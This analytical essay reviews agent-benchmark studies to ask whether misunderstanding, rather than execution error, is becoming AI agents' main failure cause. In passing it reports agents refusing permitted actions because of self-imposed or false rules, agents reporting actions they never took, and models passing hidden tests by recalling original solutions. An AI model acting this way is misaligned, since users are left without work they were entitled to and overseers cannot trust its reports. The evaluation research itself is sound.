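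Each run behind the breakdown also had a cost limit of $2. GPT-5 never submitted a solution in 394 of its 541 failures. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks in these runs and 41.8% in the main results, for which Deng and colleagues mention no cost limit. Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% and 42.7%. The difference for GPT-5 is more than a hundred tasks, or about a fifth of its labelled failures, so the breakdown partly measures which models can solve tasks within the $2 limit.

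The totals are also odd, since GPT-4o has 789 labelled failures on a test of 731 tasks. Only GPT-5's total matches the number of tasks it left unsolved, so the mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the 70% share of its failures attributed to tool use, which is the result that counts most against the forecast. A strong model from 2025 could still fail mainly on execution when its instructions were clear and its budget was tight.

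### What do stronger models get wrong instead?

Ranaldi and colleagues sorted each failed run into one of five categories: wrong output, a change to a file the agent should have left alone, reaching the step limit, repeated malformed actions, or an execution error. Wrong output was the largest category for the stronger models. The smallest models most often failed by reaching the step limit, which accounted for 43% of EuroLLM's failures.

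This looks like the shift the forecast predicts, but the label "wrong output" describes a result, not its cause. An agent that adds up the right expenses incorrectly gets the same label as one that adds up the wrong expenses.

According to the scores, about a fifth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed runs and an eighth of EuroLLM's met every requirement but damaged something else. In one Italian task, the user asked the agent to mark a building case as expired in the current year's register. Gemini first wrote the change into an outdated copy, then found the right file and changed that too. Its interpretation of the request was correct but it opened the wrong register, so this is an execution error, even though every command worked.

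Ranaldi and colleagues looked more closely at 400 failures and found six patterns:

- Editing a file that resembled the target (24.6%)
- Reading the same material repeatedly without acting (19.1%)
- Using a broad system command that affected other files (17.8%)
- Writing dates or numbers in the conventions of another country (15.2%)
- Stopping after meeting only some of the requirements (13.7%)
- Sending an action in the wrong format (9.6%)

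Only the fourth pattern is fairly clearly a misunderstanding. In a French task, the agent had to report a reimbursement of 42,56 euros, and an agent that wrote 42.56 would have failed despite getting the sum right. Nobody had told the agent to use a decimal comma, but a French colleague would expect one. This pattern caused 6.8% of failures in English and 21.4% in other languages. An agent that stopped early may have missed a requirement, lost track of it or wrongly believed it had finished. If we count all the early stops as misunderstandings too, misunderstandings make up 29% of failures, and the other 71% look like execution errors. Ranaldi and colleagues don't split these patterns by model, though, so the strongest models could have a different mix.

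The same difficulty appears in the examples from Ritchie and colleagues, who place the failures of strong models mainly in their top two levels, common-sense reasoning and "groundedness" (keeping to the facts at hand). In one groundedness failure, Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions gave the current date as September 2025, but the model searched for orders from August 2024 and reported them as orders from August 2025. That is closer to losing track of a fact than to misunderstanding the customer.

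In one of the common-sense failures, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It read but didn't flag a message from a parent who wanted a refund for something their son had bought without permission, and who mentioned that the package had arrived. A person would infer that the item had to be sent back. GPT-5 may have misunderstood the category by defining returns too narrowly, or it may have understood the category but failed to connect the refund request with the delivery, which would be an execution error.

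### Agents that understand the problem and don't act

In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models as personal assistants. They wrote eight simulated 60-day lives, each with 24 problems hidden among everyday events. For example, an insurer reports a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt for it. The agent had to notice the problem, get any permission it needed and act before a deadline. Six systems each went through every simulation three times, and together they failed 2,096 of 3,456 times.

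Language models proposed a main cause for each failure, and people checked every label against the original record. Zhang and colleagues set aside 160 failures that came only from genuine limits, such as a used-up quota, and classified the other 1,936.

| System | Success rate | Information gap | Action not taken or adjusted | Self-imposed restriction | State error | Execution error | Insufficient evidence |
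|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3% | 18.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 1.7% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.3% | 10.1% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 0.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 35.8% | 24.9% | 12.9% | 29.8% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 9.3% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 23.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 13.7% | 47.7% | 22.3% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 11.8% |
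| All | | 30.2% | 21.3% | 18.9% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 21.3% |

Only 2.0% of these failures are execution errors, but this supports the forecast less strongly than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues use the term for a narrow set of faults, such as a wrong parameter or steps in the wrong order. The separating test also counts a failure as an execution error when an agent understands a problem but lets the deadline pass. Adding failures to take or adjust an action, and state errors such as using an outdated status, raises the figure to about 30%. The 2.0% also doesn't show that stronger models make fewer execution errors, because Grok, the weakest system, had a lower share of these narrow errors than DeepSeek, the second strongest.

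Self-imposed restrictions, where an agent holds back because of a rule that doesn't exist, come closest to misunderstanding. Some agents, for example, misread a ban on making commitments as a ban on asking questions. But the category also includes wrong beliefs about how a process works. In one case, Qwen knew what the user needed but misunderstood why an office had returned a rent-review request. The evidence didn't match the procedure, but Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to wait for it. It was still waiting five days later.

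A false rule can be enough to stop a capable agent from taking a permitted action. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly said it couldn't contact anyone, at one point in each of six simulations. The model made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with that note, and in all 60 when they corrected it.

Astra, the strongest system, had by far the smallest share of these restrictions, with 5 of its 211 classified failures. We might expect a large share if misunderstandings became more prominent as models improved. However, 39% of Astra's failures had no identifiable cause, and nearly half were information gaps, where the agent didn't find, combine or retain the facts it needed in time. Most of these gaps are probably execution errors, since an assistant that never opens the insurer's letter hasn't misread what its user wants. But someone could argue that the user's task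 was to deal with this bill, so an agent unaware of the bill wasn't working on that task at all. Misunderstanding would then be Astra's main problem.

Much of Astra's advantage over DeepSeek lies in following through on problems that both agents understood. Zhang and colleagues found 275 cases in which both had identified the problem correctly and in time. Astra resolved 262 of them and DeepSeek 207. In one case, a user returning to work had committed to 24 hours a week, but an official portal assigned 35 hours of job searching. Both agents noticed the conflict. Astra asked the user for permission and submitted a correction request the next day, while DeepSeek saved a note and waited for the official to become available. This difference supports the premise that execution improves in stronger systems. It also shows that DeepSeek, with a success rate of 48%, still had much room to improve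 its execution.

### Software that passes the agent's own tests

The tests an agent writes for its own program give some indication of what it thought the program should do. Zeng and colleagues had agents rebuild 50 software projects and compared the agents' tests with tests adapted from the original projects. The rebuilt programs passed 93% of the agents' tests but only 60% of the adapted ones.

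We would expect that gap if agents often misread the requirements and implemented their misreading well. But the agents kept debugging until their own tests passed, and those tests may not have covered the hardest parts. An ordinary bug in an untested function would produce the same gap.

Zeng and colleagues also sorted the unmet requirements by what was wrong with the code. The feature was missing in 32.4% of cases, incomplete in 18.1% and incorrect in 34.1%. The other 15.3% failed because something they depended on had failed. A missing feature suggests that the agent overlooked a requirement, but the agent could also have run into difficulty and moved on. The researchers' separate analysis of causes, in which they attributed about half of the failures to overlooked or misread requirements, is more informative, but it covered only one model.

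### A closer look at failures in the terminal

The most detailed comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose labelling method and categories the first section described. They ran 21 systems, pairing each of seven models with each of three harnesses, and kept only the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that all 21 had attempted. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results describe the models of 2025.

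The researchers traced 57.9% of the failures to epistemic errors, where the agent had the information it needed but misused it, and 32.8% to a lack of competence. Most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment. They conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they can't do the task. That may be correct, but misusing information covers much more than misunderstanding the task.

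| Cause of failure | Share | Class by the separating test |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 30.7% | Misunderstanding if about the task, execution error if about the environment |
| Specification neglect | 14.9% | Misunderstanding, lost constraint or disregarded constraint |
| Misread output, ignored signal or premature action | 12.2% | Mostly execution error |
| Knowledge gap | 24.0% | Execution error |
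| Capability limitation | 8.8% | Execution error |
| Environment blocker or other | 9.4% | Neither |

Only the first two rows could contain many misunderstandings, and together they total 45.6%. Misunderstandings would reach that figure only if every false premise were about the task and the agent had misread every requirement it neglected. They would then be about as common as execution errors, at 45.0%. But some false premises concern the environment, such as Gemini's belief that it lacked permission to create a directory. If half of them do, misunderstandings fall to about 30% and execution errors rise to about 60%.

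Their live monitor judged partway through each run whether it could still succeed. Giving the monitor the task's requirements raised the share of false-premise failures it caught from 15% to 32%, and the share of competence failures from 12% to 30%. Because both shares rose by similar amounts, the first increase is not good evidence that many of the false premises were about the task. Knowing the goal helps an observer recognise many kinds of failure, including those of an agent that understood the goal but couldn't reach it.

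The comparison between systems provides little support for the forecast. Each cell below shows the pass rate, followed by the share of failures that were epistemic.

| Harness | GPT-5 | Claude | Devstral | DeepSeek | Kimi | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE | 34% / 49% | 35% / 64% | 36% / 59% | 27% / 58% | 33% / 62% | 29% / 60% | 19% / 57% |
| OpenHands | 45% / 51% | 35% / 57% | 31% / 52% | 35% / 64% | 31% / 51% | 31% / 44% | 30% / 62% |
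| Terminus2 | 39% / 63% | 40% / 80% | 41% / 57% | 43% / 64% | 33% / 59% | 29% / 51% | 40% / 58% |

Zhao and colleagues don't report a correlation between pass rate and epistemic share, but calculating it from their percentages gives r = 0.27. (An r of 1 would mean the two rise together in a perfect line, and an r of 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.) Differences in pass rate would account for about 7% of the variation in epistemic share. With only 21 systems, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.63, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the same seven models appear three times. Without Claude in Terminus2, the system with the 80% share, r falls to 0.16.

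The best system, GPT-5 in OpenHands, had a lower epistemic share of failures than most of the others. Gemini's pass rate more than doubled when it moved from MiniSWE to Terminus2, but its epistemic share only went from 57% to 58% because epistemic and other failures fell at nearly the same rate. In every 1,000 attempts, epistemic failures fell from about 460 to 350 and other failures from about 350 to 250. For misunderstanding to become dominant as the forecast predicts, other failures would have to fall considerably faster than epistemic ones.

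None of the 21 systems passed even half of the tasks, and the pattern of execution errors may be different once agents succeed on 90% or more. At these lower success rates, recovering from errors seems to matter a great deal. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Among the runs with such signs, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

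### What comparing models cannot show about change over time

A weak model's execution errors can hide its misunderstandings. Ritchie and colleagues say that weaker models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the obstacle, because they had already failed at something simpler. Suppose two models each misunderstand 10% of tasks, but execution errors ruin 80% of the weak model's runs and 20% of the strong model's. If annotators record a misunderstanding only when the execution was otherwise sound, they will record one in 2% of the weak model's runs and 8% of the strong model's. Misunderstanding's share of failures will rise from about 2% to 29%, although both models understand users equally well. If annotators instead count every misunderstood task, they will find misunderstandings in 10% of each model's runs, but the share will still rise from 12% to 36% because the strong model has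 fewer failures overall.

Strong and weak models also fail on different tasks, even within the same test. If a strong model solves all the clear tasks, its remaining failures will come from the ambiguous ones, and the mix of causes will look very different from that of a model that fails on everything. To find out whether understanding had improved, researchers would need to check how the strong model handled the tasks that the weak one misunderstood.

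Models can differ in why they fail even when they are about equally strong. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen3.8 Max succeeded almost equally often, with 208 and 206 successes out of 576, but information gaps caused 46% of Fable's classified failures and 25% of Qwen's. A similar 21-point difference between a strong and a weak model would therefore be little evidence of how strength affects the causes of failure.

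Astra also ran in a different harness from the other five assistants. It used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, while the others shared a harness that began a new conversation each day and carried over saved notes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this difference could partly explain Astra's better follow-through.

Which model is stronger can depend on the harness. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash each build software alone, and Flash met 48.5% of the requirements while Pro met 43.0%. Pro took about half as many steps, and they suspect it often decided too early that it was finished. When they split the work between a developer agent and a tester agent, Pro did better than Flash (53.5% against 45.5%). When they added a third agent to design the software before development, Pro's result fell to 32.8%. They think the developer agent followed the designer's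 flawed plan instead of the user's requirements, which it also had. If they are right, adding the designer to the harness made the same model misunderstand more.

Comparing older and newer models from one company avoids some of these problems, but the results are mixed. In the coding breakdown by Deng and colleagues, tool-use failures rose from 28% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 70% with GPT-5, while wrong solutions fell from 33% to 11%. This is the opposite of the forecast, though the cost limit may have affected the two models differently. In the office tasks of Ranaldi and colleagues, malformed actions fell from 0.9 per task with GPT-4o to 0.6 with GPT-5, and both models reached the step limit in 17% of runs. Ritchie and colleagues report gains between several generations, such as from 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40% with Gemini 3 Pro, but they don't report how many failures occurred at each level.

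These comparisons also keep the tasks fixed, while users tend to give better agents longer and less precisely specified work. To show that misunderstanding is becoming the main cause of failure, a study would need to test successive versions of a model in the same harness, on tasks typical of what people were delegating when each version was in use. Annotators would also need to record misunderstandings in runs that had already failed because of execution errors.

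## Which failures survive reruns and model upgrades?

Much of the doubt about the breakdowns by model comes from inferring a cause from one failed run. Rerunning the task can help distinguish misreadings from slips, because a misreading is more likely to recur in the same form. An agent that takes "London" to mean any London airport will probably book from Luton again, while an agent that mistyped a date will probably type it correctly the next time.

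### What repeated runs measure

Researchers usually summarize repeated runs with two numbers. pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k runs, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one. If the agent solves task i with probability p_i on each independent run, the expected values over N tasks are:

pass^k = (1/N) Σ p_i^k

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The table compares three hypothetical agents that each succeed in 80% of single runs.

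| Agent | Tasks it always fails | Chance of a slip on each other task | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only stable failures | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Only slips | 0% | 20% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| Both | 10% | 11% | 90% | 50% |

A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish these agents. Five runs separate the tasks an agent never solves (100% minus pass@5) from those it solves only sometimes (pass@5 minus pass^5). The separation is rough with few runs, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it three times in a row 51% of the time and five times in a row 33% of the time.

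Repeated failure also doesn't prove misunderstanding, because a missing skill can cause the same failure on every run. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 coding tasks. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same execution error in all five runs, repeating the same commands until it used up its 250 steps without ever editing the code.

A wrong belief about the world can repeat too. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a request from a user whose VPN wouldn't connect. The knowledge base had two relevant articles. One said to install a program, and the other said that a different program was replacing it. Only 2 of 14 models passed in all three runs. An agent that recommends the outdated program has understood the request but is wrong about the facts, and the outdated article will still be in the knowledge base on a rerun.

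Sometimes the failure comes from a flaw in the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that pass rates on three Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 5% to between 67% and 80% after the benchmark was revised.

### Toloka's "comprehension problem"

The boldest claims from repeated runs come from Toloka, a company that sells evaluations and training data to AI developers. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) analysed about 75,000 graded runs by 18 models, counting some models more than once at different reasoning settings. The agents worked for simulated businesses, such as an airline, a logistics firm and a bank's HR desk. Each agent received a request, working business software and a policy document. A program then compared the final database with an expert's answer, and a run passed only if every field matched. The aim was five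 runs per task, and the best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 52% of tasks in every run.

In one task, GPT-5.5 handled a complaint about a rental home that had two bedrooms instead of the advertised three. It issued the same $313 refund in all five runs, but recorded it as a full refund, which was the expert's answer, three times and as a partial one twice. By De la Gueronniere's account, the model couldn't tell from the policy which label applied, so a misunderstanding can also be intermittent and look like a slip under the simple test.

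He found the same pattern in many tasks that GPT and Claude models failed at least twice but not every time. In about 74% of these cases, every failing run made the same error in the same field, compared with 57% across all 18 models. He concludes that most of these failures come from a fixed misconception that the model sometimes happens to avoid.

The 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because many fields allow only a few values. If a refund can only be full or partial, any two wrong answers will match, whatever caused them. Two failures also match if the agent forgot to send the same notification both times. To judge the 74%, we would need to know how often unrelated slips match by chance.

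De la Gueronniere does give a baseline for a related result. When two models from different companies failed the same task, they shared at least one field error 74% of the time, compared with 32% when he paired their failures on unrelated tasks. But this baseline doesn't correct for fields with only two possible values, where two models that both get the field wrong on the same task must give the same wrong answer.

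De la Gueronniere also compared four pairs of older and newer versions. The newer version reliably solved (in all five runs) 16–49% of the tasks that the older one had solved only sometimes, but only 1–7% of those the older one had never solved. He infers that intermittent and consistent failures differ in kind, and that upgrades fix only the intermittent ones.

Differences in task difficulty alone would produce the same contrast. Suppose an upgrade quadruples the odds of success on every task, and no task involves misunderstanding. If the old model solved a task 60% of the time, the new one solves it 86% of the time and has a 46% chance of solving it five times in a row. If the old model solved it 5% of the time, the new one solves it 17% of the time and has almost no chance of solving it five times in a row.

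The fields that agents got wrong are better evidence for a comprehension problem. On failed runs, agents got about 93% of functional fields right, such as IDs and amounts, but only about 77% of fields that depended on policy, such as a case's status or priority. Agents that looked up the policy passed about 9 percentage points more often. When they looked it up and still failed, 62% of their wrong fields were policy fields, so operating the software was evidently not their main difficulty.

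It is less clear that the agents misunderstood the policy. When they got a required customer notification wrong, 86% of the time they hadn't sent it. Some may have misread the policy, while others may have understood it but forgotten the step.

### How far can Toloka's results be trusted?

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern. De la Gueronniere flags 187 tasks on which at least 12 models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the answer key. He kept these tasks because models can agree on a wrong answer. Removing them raises the top models' pass^5 by 12 to 14 points, which implies that the flagged tasks make up at least a fifth of the test.

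He argues that the findings about repeated errors still hold because they don't depend on which tasks count towards the score. But a wrong answer key produces the same failures he describes. Models from every company give the same "wrong" answer on every run, and an upgrade doesn't change it.

A fault in the simulator could also cause intermittent failures. In the bank's HR tasks, the policy required the agent to mark a case as closed, which it could do only after the simulated user acknowledged the outcome. The simulator didn't always send that acknowledgment, so an agent that made no mistake could pass some runs and fail others, always on the same field.

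The runs were also short, at about nine turns, both on tasks that most models solved and on tasks that none solved reliably. That leaves little time for execution errors to accumulate or for an agent to lose track of an instruction. By the earlier arithmetic, misunderstanding is most likely to dominate on tasks of about this length, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

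Toloka also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The study presents the repeated errors as ready-made training targets for AI developers, who are the company's potential customers. Toloka sensibly keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether an error was a misreading.

### What causes the failures that repeat?

Ye and colleagues classified repeated failures by cause. They ran 14 models three times on each of 161 workflow tasks and found 648 model-task pairs in which the model failed all three times. After reading 100 failed trajectories, they agreed on eight types of failure and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign one to each pair. The last column shows the result of applying the separating test to their definitions.

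| Type of failure | Share | Class by the separating test |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied | 21.9% | Either |
| Wrong value in an accepted tool call | 17.6% | Mostly execution error |
| Correct procedure, inadequate content | 17.6% | Mostly execution error |
| Misunderstood the instruction | 15.6% | Misunderstanding, lost constraint or disregarded constraint |
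| Stopped with required steps never attempted | 14.2% | Execution error or lost constraint |
| Never recovered from a tool error | 8.2% | Execution error |
| Reported an action it hadn't taken | 2.5% | Execution error |
| Chose a tool that couldn't do the job | 2.5% | Execution error |

No type of failure dominates, and misunderstood instructions rank only fourth, at 15.6%. That figure includes agents that ignored a constraint they may have understood.

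Some misunderstandings are probably recorded under other labels, however. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people called Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant. This failure could be labelled a misunderstanding, because the agent filled a gap in the specification wrongly, but "wrong value in an accepted tool call" fits equally well. If half of the failures in the table's first three rows were misunderstandings, the total share of misunderstandings would rise to about 44%, still a minority.

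The sample also leans towards weaker models. Judging by their pass rates, Nemotron 3 Super contributed about 105 of the 648 pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 about 31. The strongest models could fail for a different mix of reasons. A single model, one of the 14 under test, assigned all the labels.

Mehta's coding tasks give more support to the idea of stable misreadings. Each model either passed all five runs or failed all five on most tasks. Mehta counted the failed runs on tasks where the agent submitted a solution every time and never got it right. These made up 80% of failed runs for Llama 4, 68% for GPT-5, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

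In one such task, a software library was silently converting one kind of data table, and the fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead interpreted the task as adding a warning while keeping the old behavior. GPT-5 made the same error. This is clearly a misunderstanding, because even a perfect implementation of Claude's interpretation would have been the wrong program.

Mehta applies this interpretation to the repeated failures in general, because the five wrong solutions to a task resembled one another far more than solutions to different tasks did. But attempts to fix the same bug tend to edit the same part of the program, so some resemblance is expected. The agent could have returned to a similar solution each time because it misread the task or because it lacked the same piece of knowledge.

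Mehta also had agents state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing code. The success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. Perhaps the agents restated their misreadings, or perhaps misreading wasn't the main problem.

Outside coding, failures can be much less stable. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models a total of 8,000 times on 200 questions that required looking up information. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where an agent took nearly the same steps each time, and 41–65% where its steps varied widely.

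### Newer versions on the same tasks

Ye and colleagues ran three newer models on the same 161 workflow tasks, and their results complicate Toloka's claim that upgrades leave consistent failures almost unchanged. The percentages below are calculated from the models' pass@3 and pass^3 scores.

| Model | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Never solved, as a share of all tasks not always solved |
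|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.2% | 10.0% | 70.8% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 16.1% | 75.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 15.6% | 60.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.7% | 21.4% | 62.9% | 42% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 26.1% | 16.8% | 57.1% | 61% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.8% | 17.4% | 65.8% | 49% |

In all three families, the newer model had far fewer tasks that it never solved and more that it solved only sometimes. If consistent failures were mostly misunderstandings and intermittent ones mostly slips, misunderstanding would be shrinking as a share of failures, contrary to the forecast.

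The two studies' results may differ partly because the studies count progress differently. De la Gueronniere counted a consistent failure as fixed only if the new version solved the task in all five runs. A task that went from no successes to three would still be unfixed in his figures but "sometimes solved" in the table above. The totals from Ye and colleagues don't show which tasks moved, or why. A task might have moved because the newer model learned a missing skill imperfectly, or because it now reads an ambiguous request correctly on some runs.

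More reasoning also had uneven effects. De la Gueronniere found that a higher reasoning setting led GPT-5.5 to pass 71 tasks it had failed and fail 50 it had passed. Ye and colleagues found little change for GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 rose from 32.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 55.9% at its highest, while its tool calls per run roughly doubled. That would make sense if many of Gemini's repeated failures came from not looking at enough of the data.

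Upgrades can also cause new failures. In Toloka's study, each new version failed on some tasks that its predecessor had solved every time, between 0.6% and 2.0% of the tasks the two versions shared. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 78.0% to 71.2% in one harness and from 76.8% to 75.6% in another. The smaller drop could be chance, but since the tasks were the same, the larger one suggests that the fit between model and harness matters.

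*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two pairs of successive model versions over five runs per task. Both newer versions varied less from run to run on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, as better execution should produce. But on another benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5. Neither result shows how the causes of failure changed.

### Has consistency improved over time?

If execution errors were disappearing while misreadings remained, agents should be getting more consistent, passing some tasks every time and failing the others every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They measured outcome consistency as:

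C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of successful runs on task t. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, and its score approaches 0 as the numbers of successes and failures become equal.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

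An agent scores as well on this measure for failing a task every time as for succeeding every time. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers simulated airline customer service, one agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, while another with 80.8% accuracy scores 0.65. Under the formula, a score of 0.65 over five runs means the second agent had mixed results on more than a third of the tasks. A strong agent that failed only because it misread the same tasks on every run would score close to 1.

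Another of their findings fits the forecast better. Most models coped well when the experimenters made tools time out or return errors, with little room left to improve. But many still did worse when the experimenters reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and the size of the drop varied between models. The newest models improved modestly here too. The study covers only two benchmarks, though, with one harness for each, and only 26 airline tasks remained after the researchers excluded those with known errors.

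### Systematic and random error on longer tasks

Toloka's nine-turn runs leave open whether failures stay as stable when tasks get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

The measurements for coding tasks are based on which software tests the agent's program passed. If the agent passes a given test with probability p, its average squared error on that test is 1 − p, which splits into (1 − p)² of bias and p(1 − p) of variance. If it never passes a test, all of the error is bias. A test it passes 80% of the time has an error of 0.20, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance.

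The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question, from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Because harder tasks tend to take longer, the researchers also compared runs on the same coding task. Variance made up a larger share of the error in runs with more actions than usual than in shorter runs, even though the two groups scored about equally well.

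In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same long HR workflow three times and got much further in some runs than in others. Each step in a long workflow depends on earlier ones, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, a smaller share of larger models' errors was random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or grew with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps. For misunderstanding to dominate, as forecast, execution would have to improve faster than understanding.

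This evidence is also limited because bias includes stable gaps in skill as well as misreadings, and the models date from 2025. The experiments that measured bias also used tasks with well-defined answers, which left little room to misunderstand what the user wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect a different result where developers have specified the training objective badly. They argue that as models become more capable, random error and failures to learn the objective could both shrink towards zero, leaving the error in the objective itself as the main problem. This argument is close to the reasoning behind the forecast, but it concerns what developers train for instead of what users ask for.

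## What are the remaining failures on nearly solved benchmarks?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The failures that remain are its residual failures. If misunderstanding becomes the main cause of failure as execution improves, residual failures should show it most clearly. A model that solves nine tasks out of ten can evidently use the tools and write the code, so a lack of skill seems a less likely explanation for the tenth.

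But benchmarks contain broken tasks, which don't go away when models improve. If a share b of the tasks reject correct solutions, and a model fails a share f of the sound tasks, then broken tasks make up this share of its failures:

share = b / [b + (1 − b)f]

The table sets b at 10% and assumes that no model passes a broken task.

| Failure rate on sound tasks | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures on broken tasks | Share |
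|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 100 | 18% |
| 10% | 190 | 100 | 53% |
| 2% | 118 | 100 | 85% |

The forecast applies this same arithmetic to misunderstood tasks instead of broken ones. The two are also easy to confuse. On a broken task, a capable agent writes working code that differs from what the tests expect, which looks like solving the wrong problem. An annotator who trusted the tests would conclude that misunderstandings were becoming the main cause of failure as models improved, even if every agent had understood every request.

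### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report or feature request and the code from before developers addressed it. Its patch must pass tests it never sees. Those tests come from the change the project's developers accepted, so they can depend on details of that change that the report or request doesn't mention.

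Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

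Auditors found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks they reviewed (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for. The other 7 had assorted problems.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug, as requested, and then failed the tests for the other two.

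The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score about 84%. A model scoring 80.9% fails about 96 tasks. If those include all 82 flawed ones, only about 14 failures are useful evidence about the model. OpenAI doesn't break down why o3 struggled with the 56 audited tasks that had no serious flaw, which are the ones that could test the forecast.

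The 16% figure may be too low, because the audit skipped the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, had earlier put the share of flawed tasks lower, at 5–10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

However, a model that fails a flawed test may still have written a bad patch. METR checked this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR showed maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. The maintainers found valid patches for only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks with persistent failures, and an agent can write a bad patch for a task whose tests would also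 have rejected a good one. METR's sample was also small and not random, and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

### How can a model pass a flawed test?

Some models now score well above 84%. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, reports that it scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if all its failures were among them. A commenter on the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had assumed that the benchmark topped out well below 100% and wasn't sure such a score was possible.

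A model can pass tests for details that the task description doesn't specify if it reproduces those details from the original developers' solution, which always passes. It can sometimes do this from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

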